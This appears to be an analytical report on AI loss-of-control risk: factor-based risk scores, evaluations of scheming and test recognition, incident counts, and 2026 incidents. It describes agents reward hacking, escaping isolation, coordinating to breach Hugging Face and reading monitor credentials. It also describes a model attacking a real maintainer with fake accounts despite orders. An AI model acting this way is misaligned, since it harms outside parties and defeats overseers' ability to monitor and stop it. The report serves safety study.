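| The same, where agents pursue hidden aims | 0.62 |
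| The same, where agents conspire with other AI systems | 0.64 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that failures rose in a perfectly straight line with the scores, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the straight line accounts for, which is 71% for 0.84 but only 32% for 0.57. The scores were therefore better at ranking models overall than at predicting which model would fail in which scenario. A company that has already chosen a model needs predictions for each scenario to decide which jobs not to give it.

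OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to exploit it. A regulator who looked only at capability would have missed these differences.

### Why the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks

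The correlation of 0.84 is based on only 13 models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the models as independent, when five are versions of Qwen and two come from DeepSeek. Models from one family may have similar scores and similar failures for reasons that don't apply to other families.

Huang and colleagues also built the scenarios from the same aspects as the scores. Each scenario combines one aspect of each factor, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and they recalculated the score for that scenario from those three aspects alone. This is like predicting students' exam marks from a mock exam on the same topics. The result is still useful because many of the 29 tasks are short questions, which cost much less to run than long simulations. But it is weaker evidence about dangers that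 neither set of tests covers.

Some prompts also supplied the harmful aim. In one scenario, an agent must analyse a piece of malware and then destroy it. Huang and colleagues describe the danger as curiosity that overrides the agent's instructions, but in the example they print, those instructions tell the agent to keep a hidden copy. An agent that obeyed therefore failed the case. Obedience to harmful instructions is a real risk, but it calls for different remedies from those needed when a model forms a harmful aim without prompting.

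GPT-4.1 acted as both the monitor and the judge that decided whether a dangerous action had taken place. Unlike the monitor, the judge was told what to look for and could inspect the agent's files. An action hidden so well that both missed it would still count as safe, so the failure rates may be too low for the models that are best at hiding what they do.

The largest gap is that Huang and colleagues do not report whether multiplying the three factors predicted failures better than averaging them would have, or better than capability alone. A model that scores 0.5 on all three factors has the same average as one that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but their products are 0.125 and 0.045, so multiplying makes the first nearly three times as risky. Huang and colleagues do point out that the most capable models were not always the riskiest, which is evidence against using capability alone. Their reason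 for multiplying is theoretical. They argue that a capable model with bad motives remains controllable if it is poor at evading monitoring. Without a comparison with averaging, the results do not show that loss of control requires all three factors.

### Changing one factor at a time

Experiments provide better evidence of causes than a correlation does, and Huang and colleagues ran several on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on examples of better behaviour for some or all of the five aspects of motive, or told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at. They did not try to reduce capability because they knew of no way to remove dangerous knowledge without making the model much less useful.

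| Change | Failure rate | Average score on five ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 86.2 |
| Train on the worst aspect of motive | 28% | 85.2 |
| Train on the three worst aspects | 25% | 85.7 |
| Train on all five aspects | 25% | 83.5 |
| Inform the monitor | 30% | Same model, so no change |
| Train on the three worst aspects and inform the monitor | 22% | 85.7 |

Training on the three worst aspects (self-preservation, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy) prevented as many failures as training on all five, and did less damage to the model's abilities. A developer that knows where a model is weak can apparently correct only those weaknesses.

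Informing the monitor lowered the average failure rate over all four kinds of danger by only two percentage points. Failures fell from 48% to 37% where agents sabotaged rivals, and from 22% to 17% where they conspired. Since each kind has 100 cases, failures in the other two must have risen by about four points on average. Huang and colleagues had told the monitor to watch for deception and persuasion, which may have made it more likely to overlook other tricks.

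The combined experiment doesn't show whether the factors multiply. Training removed 22% of the failures and informing the monitor removed 6%, so if the effects multiply, using both should leave a failure rate of about 23%. Subtracting the two reductions, seven and two percentage points, from the original 32% also gives 23%. The observed rate of 22% is close to both predictions. Larger reductions would make it possible to tell which is right, because the two predictions differ more as the effects grow.

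### Grading the wider evidence

In a broader review published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence that AI systems have eight properties relevant to loss of control, and rated 19 studies on three kinds of validity.

Suppose researchers test persuasion by asking a model to write essays and volunteers to rate how convincing they are. The test has construct validity if it measures persuasion rather than only good writing. It has content validity if it covers enough of persuasion, which also includes long conversations and exploiting someone's loyalties. It has external validity if the result would hold outside the experiment, for example when an agent asks a tired engineer for a password.

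Three of the reviewers independently rated each kind of validity as reasonable, a reason for caution, or insufficient. A study with any insufficient rating counted as "speculative", regardless of its findings. A study with at least two reasonable ratings and no insufficient one made a property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on its findings. The remaining studies made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The reviewers then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more generous ratings would change the result.

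| Property | Assessments | Verdict | With stricter ratings | With more generous ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking, self-preservation, persuasion, goal misgeneralisation | 1 or 2 each | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
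| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, which could be high even if the evidence is weak. They did not calculate this overall judgement from the eight properties, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties combine.

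No study earned a reasonable rating for external validity. Better experiments could raise it for some properties, but only up to a point. Researchers could not show beyond doubt that a model can copy itself across the internet and survive there without letting it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators not to demand the same standard of proof for loss of control as for risks that are easier to test safely.

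The ratings are also fairly coarse. All three reviewers agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and nearly four-fifths of their individual ratings were "caution", so the method does little to separate better studies from worse ones. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking demonstrations of danger, yet no property reached "highly plausible".

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and its verdict on situational awareness is now out of date. The most highly rated study in the review found that models of the time failed tests of it. Other researchers found that models could recognise tests, but the reviewers worried that these models had memorised well-known test questions. By 2026, models such as Claude 4.6 often stated during testing that they were being tested. A model can behave differently whether it recognises a test from memory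 or through insight into its own situation, so the distinction hardly matters to anyone who relies on the results.

### Models that recognise tests

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, included evidence in 2026 that models recognise when they are being tested. This recognition can distort measurements of their propensity to misbehave enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose two models never misbehave in tests they recognise, and otherwise behave as they do in ordinary use. The model that misbehaves more in ordinary use could then appear safer if it recognises more of the tests.

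| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in ordinary use | 2.5% of tasks | 4% of tasks |
| Recognises tests | 20% of the time | 75% of the time |
| Misbehaves in tests | 2% | 1% |

The newer model looks twice as safe but is considerably more dangerous. A developer could correct for this by discarding the tests a model recognised, but only if the model's output always showed that it had recognised them.

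The problem complicates a score like that of Huang and colleagues, because monitoring evasion includes abilities that could distort their other two measurements. A model with true values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 should score 0.14, but it would score 0.07 if it concealed half of its misaligned motive during testing. Huang and colleagues looked for concealed abilities by asking some questions twice, telling the model once that it was in a monitored evaluation and once that nobody was watching. The low average for sandbagging is reassuring if the models treated those statements as true. Huang and colleagues do not report how often models identified the 400 simulated cases as tests.

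A model that recognizes that a crisis is artificial can also look worse than it is, because it may treat the scenario as fiction and play the part of a villainous AI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists this among the criticisms of experiments on scheming.

More realistic tests are one answer. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code, with opportunities to scheme. The models did not scheme unprompted, but some did when a prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed. The models rarely showed signs of recognising a test, and when they did, the cause was usually one of these prompts rather than the setting. This is good evidence that realistic tests are possible, at least for the models and coding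 work studied.

Even a realistic test can mislead if its scoring is wrong. The forum post *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes an experiment in which a standard detector recorded Claude Opus responding to a harmful plan in only 12% of runs. The model had responded in every run, usually by reporting the plan openly, but the detector counted only secret actions. A developer using that detector could have mistaken a model that openly reports harmful plans for one that rarely responds to them.

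### Incidents in real use

Studying incidents among ordinary users avoids the problem of artificial tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the Loss of Control Observatory in London, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory searches for these incidents on the social network X. It recorded 158 in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

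Despite the Observatory's name, these incidents are not losses of control under the international definition. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that a case counts as an incident if there is clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. Examples include AI systems that imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission, and the agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. Most incidents did no significant harm, though a growing share involved more severe deception or misalignment.

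Shaffer Shane and Mylius, who work at the centre with Hobbs, collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation, and used words suggesting scheming or alarm. A cheap AI model discarded most of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded these from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing duplicates and experiments left 698 incidents. On a sample of 52 posts, Claude agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

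Incidents were about as frequent in July, at 9.9 a day, as in late winter. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 319 between 9 February and 12 March, or about 10.0 a day. If the method stayed the same, the jump from June to July was largely a return to that earlier level. News reports nevertheless presented the July figure as a record, as in the headline of the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) gives a higher figure of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, which would be a record, but only about an eighth above the late-winter rate.

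A rise in the count does not have to mean that AI systems are behaving worse. The number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = tasks people give to AI × incidents per task × share of incidents that someone posts

If each of these grew by 25%, reports would almost double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.95). News of the attack on Hugging Face, which became public in July, could also make users more likely to notice odd behaviour and post about it.

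Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing attention. Between the first and last months of their study, incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that the first AI model had flagged as possible scheming rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The number of incidents per flagged post nearly tripled, which is hard to explain by increased discussion alone. But people may also have given AI agents far more work in March than in October, or let them work longer without supervision, and the comparison does not account for either change.

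Other counts are so different that they mostly reflect who was counting.

- METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception.
- The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories and covers all kinds of AI harm, added 148 incidents from May to July, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*.
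- OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses.

Whether AI incidents seem to be rising or falling can depend on what they are compared with. The OECD notes that incidents have recently seemed to attract more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The Observatory's count is probably too low, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed, recognised as important and posted about on X. Most of the people who do this are software developers. An agent that successfully deceives its user will never appear in the data. The count is therefore more useful for showing that behaviour seen in experiments also occurs in real use than for comparing how safe different models are.

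### Forecasts made before release

In a convincing test of the factors, an outside evaluator would publish a model's scores before its release, along with a forecast of how often the model would act against its users' intentions, such as three times in every million coding tasks. After the release, the developer would examine a random sample of the model's real work and publish the actual rate. The forum post *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes this second step, a search through records of deployed models to find what fraction involve scheming. Most of these records are available only to the developers, and OpenAI already monitors nearly all of its internal coding traffic.

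Real use also provides far more data than any simulation. A model that passed all 400 independent test cases could still fail up to about 0.75% of the time, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail 75,000 times over 10 million tasks.

The evaluator should publish four rival forecasts for each model. Three would be based on the product of the three factors, their average, and capability alone, and the fourth would repeat the previous model's rate. If the product predicted no better than the previous model's rate, the 29 tasks would not have been worth running for forecasting. The forecasts would also have to account for each agent's access. An agent with permission to delete files will delete more of them than the same agent with read-only permission, but Huang and colleagues' score is the same for both. Comparing models in the same jobs with the same permissions would remove most of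 this problem.

The count of real incidents has to be reliable too. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. Developers could estimate how many incidents they miss by planting known examples of misbehaviour in the records they search. If a search finds 60 of 100 planted examples and 30 real incidents, the true number of incidents is probably around 50, provided the real ones are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

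Forecasts of this kind would mostly concern small incidents, and a score that predicts deleted files might not predict more serious harm. The evaluator could check whether the forecasts become less accurate as incidents become more serious. That would take much more data than the Observatory had by March, when only 30 of its 698 incidents scored 7 or higher and none scored 9.

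## Which factors failed in the incidents of 2026

Serious incidents are still too rare to forecast well, but investigators can learn a lot from a single incident if they can identify which factors were involved and whether changing one of them would have prevented it. The best-documented incident of 2026 is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but agents got online, exchanged discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*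 (2026). No person directed these steps. Most of the activity came from agents running an internal research model, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. Judging by their written reasoning, the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had answers to submit, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

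For the investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier events in training or OpenAI's response. The records were so long that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that it mentions every redaction important to the conclusions. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain the breach.

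### OpenAI's causes, sorted by factor

According to OpenAI, the agents' tendency to cheat came from their training. Models sometimes earned rewards in ways their developers had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program it could not see found a way to copy it. The agent received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the environment for shortcuts and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of training agents to work in teams.

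The second cause was the job OpenAI gave the agents, which belongs under deployment context. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks are probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up on them. OpenAI had not done enough to train its models to stop safely when a task cannot be done, and it had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board, so the figure of 47 could reflect the extra time they spent on unsolved tasks as much as the impossibility of the tasks. An agent that could report a broken task and stop would have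 avoided both problems.

Two more causes were failures of oversight. OpenAI's products come with instructions to stay within bounds and a separate model that can review risky actions before an agent takes them, but the tests had neither. This was partly deliberate, because safeguards that block cyberattacks would also hide how good a model is at them. Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning either, although OpenAI already monitored a large majority of its internal use of coding agents. The need to measure ability does not explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor can raise an alarm without making an agent less capable.

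People also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

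OpenAI then failed to notice the breach itself for about a week. The day after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

Capability and opportunity also mattered. The agents could find previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them, and they achieved more by pooling their work. Opportunity had also shaped their propensity. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could already reach the internet and a message board without permission. Weak isolation thus gave the model a chance to learn some of the behaviour it later used to escape.

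OpenAI describes the breach as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent agents, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. The combination may have been rare for any one agent, but OpenAI was running a great many. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is 86%:

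1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

The separate factors do not look rare either. In May, agents reached the internet without permission during unrelated work. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its own tests of cyber capabilities.

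### The UN panel's finding

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, explained the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). It identified the same three conditions as the international report, occurring together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

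The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition for several days in July. They did not meet the stricter international definition, because OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. The brief gives no probability that something much worse will happen and makes no recommendations, but the panel warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

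The finding that all three conditions were present is less informative than it sounds, because an agent can carry out even a trivial break-in only if it is able to, tries to, and has an opening. To decide which condition to act on, a developer needs to know how much each would have had to change to prevent the breach. The finding is also not independent support for the three-part framework, since the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, led the international report that sets out the framework.

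In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats the breach mainly as an alignment failure rather than a failure of corporate oversight. They worry that this framing makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability, which governments already know how to use.

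The missed warnings and missing monitors support Tucker and colleagues' view that OpenAI's oversight failed. The panel also blamed overlooked cybersecurity, and the two explanations are compatible. A better-run company would have stopped the agents sooner, though the agents would not have attacked anyone if they had behaved better. Tucker and colleagues' argument about responsibility is stronger. OpenAI chose the training, tasks and safeguards, so it was responsible even for a failure of alignment.

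### How each view explains the breach

All six ways of dividing the risk can account for the breach, but they emphasise different parts of it.

| View of the risk | Main explanation | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Three conditions | The agents had the ability, a tendency to cheat and a way out | Which of the three would have been easiest to change? |
| Chains and fault trees | Several failures happened together, and preventing one might have been enough | How far did one failure make the others more likely? |
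| Deployment, affordances and permissions | OpenAI asked agents to attack software in a place from which they could reach other systems | Would tighter limits have held against agents that find unknown flaws? |
| Limits on capability | A weaker model could not have found those flaws | How weak would it have to be? |
| Failure of organisations | Staff saw warnings, but nobody with a full picture stopped the tests | Why did the agents cheat at all? |
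| Competition and incentives | Pressure to move quickly left safeguards behind | Did this pressure affect any particular decision? |

The published record supports the organisational explanation most directly, because it includes dated decisions that people could have made differently. An analyst using hazard analysis would start from the decision on 27 June and ask what the staff on call knew and whether they thought it was their job to stop a test. Competition has the least direct support, because OpenAI does not list it as a cause and nothing in its account shows that a rival's progress led anyone to skip a safeguard. It may still have contributed, since companies are unlikely to volunteer that explanation.

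The failures reinforced each other, so a fault tree that treated them as independent would be misleading. The agents learned to cheat partly because isolation during training was weak, and they then looked for more weaknesses in it. Better isolation in May might therefore have reduced their propensity to cheat as well as prevented the escape.

It is harder to judge how much of the behaviour the agents' instructions encouraged because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI did not publish the prompt. The attack would look more like obedience if the prompt demanded success by any means, and the agents' propensity would look worse if it clearly ruled out attacks on other companies.

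### What happened when OpenAI changed one factor

After the outage, OpenAI in effect tested what happens when only opportunity changes. On 5 and 6 July it closed the routes it had found, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the affected service. It restarted the tests on 7 July, still with the unsolved tasks and without monitoring the agents' reasoning. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. This shows that closing known gaps may gain a company little time when its agents are still looking for others, although it was not a controlled experiment and a more thorough repair might have held for longer.

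OpenAI later tested a change to the agents' set-up, using an evaluation it built to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. When the model was given the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products, compromises fell by a factor of more than 100. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

This is the largest reported effect of a single change in this case, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the rate "can drop" by this much, which leaves open how often it does. The baseline was the lighter, more generic instructions that OpenAI uses when it tests research models. The instructions and the harness also changed together, so the result does not show which of them mattered more.

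Better instructions could affect a large group of agents quite differently from a single agent, because agents influence one another. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first carried on as if someone had authorised it. Other agents refused to take part. If each agent that joins an attack draws in 1.5 others on average, the group keeps growing. If better instructions made agents half as willing to join, each would draw in only 0.75 others and the group would eventually stop growing. But a single agent that ignored its instructions might still find a flaw and do serious damage with it.

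A company also can't rely on instructions when someone else controls the model, such as a thief who has stolen the weights or a user of an open-weight model.

The third change concerned oversight. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved this monitoring with hindsight, making it better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved in the breach. The finding shows that the agents' reasoning contained visible warning signs, but it is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch a new kind of attack or how many false alarms it would raise.

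An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alarm on 27 June led responders to the message board two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. Better monitoring might have produced a second alarm that people misjudged in the same way, which is why OpenAI's later reforms include rules for when staff must pause a run.

### The UK institute's replays

OpenAI's agents broke through limits on their access, whereas Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in a UK AISI test that July. The test used a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which an outside partner told Claude that it had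 no internet access but had connected it by mistake.

In the worst of the UK runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. If that mistake was the only cause, telling the model that the people were real should have stopped the attack.

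Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. These additions indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. They let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone. In separate runs, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

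About four additions were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added as well, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues treat those three attacks as a cause for concern, and an agent that ignores a direct order one time in eight is plainly unsafe. But the order also made a big difference, since the model had attacked every time without it. With only 25 runs, the true attack rate with the order could be anywhere from about 3% to 31% (95% confidence interval). A company would normally put such an order in the agent's main instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

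The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of notes for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model may instead have expected everything to be staged because models usually meet cybersecurity challenges in simulations, but this does not easily explain why the same model, when asked directly, said that the attack would harm a real person.

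Other models showed the same mismatch. Of the seven models the researchers replayed in this way, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

### The same setting with different models

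Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber safeguards attacked real targets. UK AISI also accepts that its test design contributed to some degree. But if the setting explained everything, other models should have behaved similarly in it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, again with the safeguards off. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, so the agents were under some of the same pressure as those at OpenAI. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

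| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The differences are far too large for the setting alone to explain, but they may not reflect propensity alone. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Their better results could therefore come from better alignment or from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet.

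### Why propensity cannot be separated from the setting

The experiments and natural tests from the two incidents can be set side by side, although they measure different things.

| Factor | Change tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | OpenAI closed the known routes to the internet and restarted its tests | Agents were back online within about a day |
| Propensity and oversight | OpenAI used the instructions and harness from its products | Over 100 times less compromise of infrastructure, in preliminary experiments |
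| Oversight | OpenAI applied its current monitoring to records of the breach | An alarm more than a day before the breach, from a monitor improved with hindsight |
| Propensity, through information | Järviniemi and colleagues told Mythos 5 that its target was real | No fall in the attack rate |
| Propensity, through instructions | They added an order not to attack | Attacks in 3 of 25 runs |
| Propensity, through the choice of model | They gave eight models the same 100 challenges | Attempts to deliver malicious code in 0% to 60% of runs |

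Mythos 5 took some unauthorised action in 21% of the original runs, tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated challenges, and attacked in every replay that didn't forbid it. None of these figures is its true propensity. The replays began just as the model was about to attack, so a high rate is unsurprising, and the simulated challenges began after earlier attempts had failed. A measurement of propensity is useful only with a description of the task, the instructions and the point at which the test began.

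The three factors are harder to separate than the division suggests. An instruction to stay within bounds is part of an agent's surroundings, and a company can change it as easily as a permission, but it works by changing what the agent tends to do. One analyst could reasonably credit OpenAI's hundredfold reduction to a safer deployment, and another to a better propensity. If each entered it in a different part of the same risk model, they would count one improvement twice.

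Because of the overlap, a developer can improve an agent's behaviour without retraining the model, but a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. OpenAI's safeguards for customers did not restrain the agents in its own tests, where the model had different instructions, harder tasks and much more time.

Limited capability can also hide a model's propensity to attack. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back from an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Most of the other models more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders but never tried to deliver one, while Opus 5.5 did not get even that far. A test that counted only attempts at delivery would have scored both models zero, although a slightly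 more capable GPT-5.5 might have gone through with an attack.

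## Who can act on which factor: developers and governments

Hugging Face could not retrain the agents that attacked it, cut off their access or stop their run. OpenAI could have done all three, and a government could have required it to. One organisation may be able to change a factor that another cannot, so each has to choose among the factors it can change.

### Five tests for choosing a lever

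Five questions help in comparing levers:

- **Effect:** how much does the risk fall if someone changes this factor and nothing else?
- **Cost:** how much money, computing power and usefulness does the change take?
- **Speed:** how soon does it start to work?
- **Verification:** can outsiders check that the company has really made the change?
- **Durability:** will it still work on the next, more capable system?

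Verification matters most when one organisation depends on another to act. A developer knows whether its monitors are switched on, but a regulator or a rival needs evidence that they are.

Two of OpenAI's reforms show how the tests work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would train its most capable models against cheating at more stages and teach them to be more honest about what they had done. The company also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. If an alarm suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

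| Test | Training against cheating | Monitoring with a duty to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Fewer attempts. In the Tsinghua experiment, training one model against three bad tendencies cut failures from 32% to 25% | Shorter attacks. OpenAI's improved monitor would have raised an alarm over a day before the July breach |
| Cost | Researchers' time and perhaps some loss of ability | About 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models |
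| Speed | Slow, because the developer has to train the model again | Weeks |
| Verification | Hard, because a model may recognise the test | Easier, because an auditor can stage an escape and time the response |
| Durability | Unknown, because a model may learn to hide its cheating | Unknown, because a model may hide its reasoning or attack the monitor |

A developer that could do only one of these this month should probably extend its monitoring, which works sooner and is easier to check. But monitoring covers only the developer's own computers, so if someone steals the model, the developer's only remaining safeguard is how the model was trained.

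To remain effective, a monitor needs protection from the agents it watches. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alarm.

Training and monitoring can also interfere with each other. If a monitor raises fewer alarms after new training, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned which thoughts set off the alarm. A developer that never uses the alarms to train the model has a better chance of telling which happened.

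### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, each with different safeguards. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards | Factors they act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Opportunity, including oversight |
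| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work | Training for good behaviour, filters and monitoring | Propensity and oversight |
| Public release | Work for customers | Training for good behaviour, filters and investigation of suspicious accounts | Propensity and oversight |

OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access during research. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, and fixes the gaps they find. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company did not claim its isolation was impossible to breach. The tests also depend on the models doing their best. A model could hide a gap to keep a way out, so people or a different developer's model should do some of the testing.

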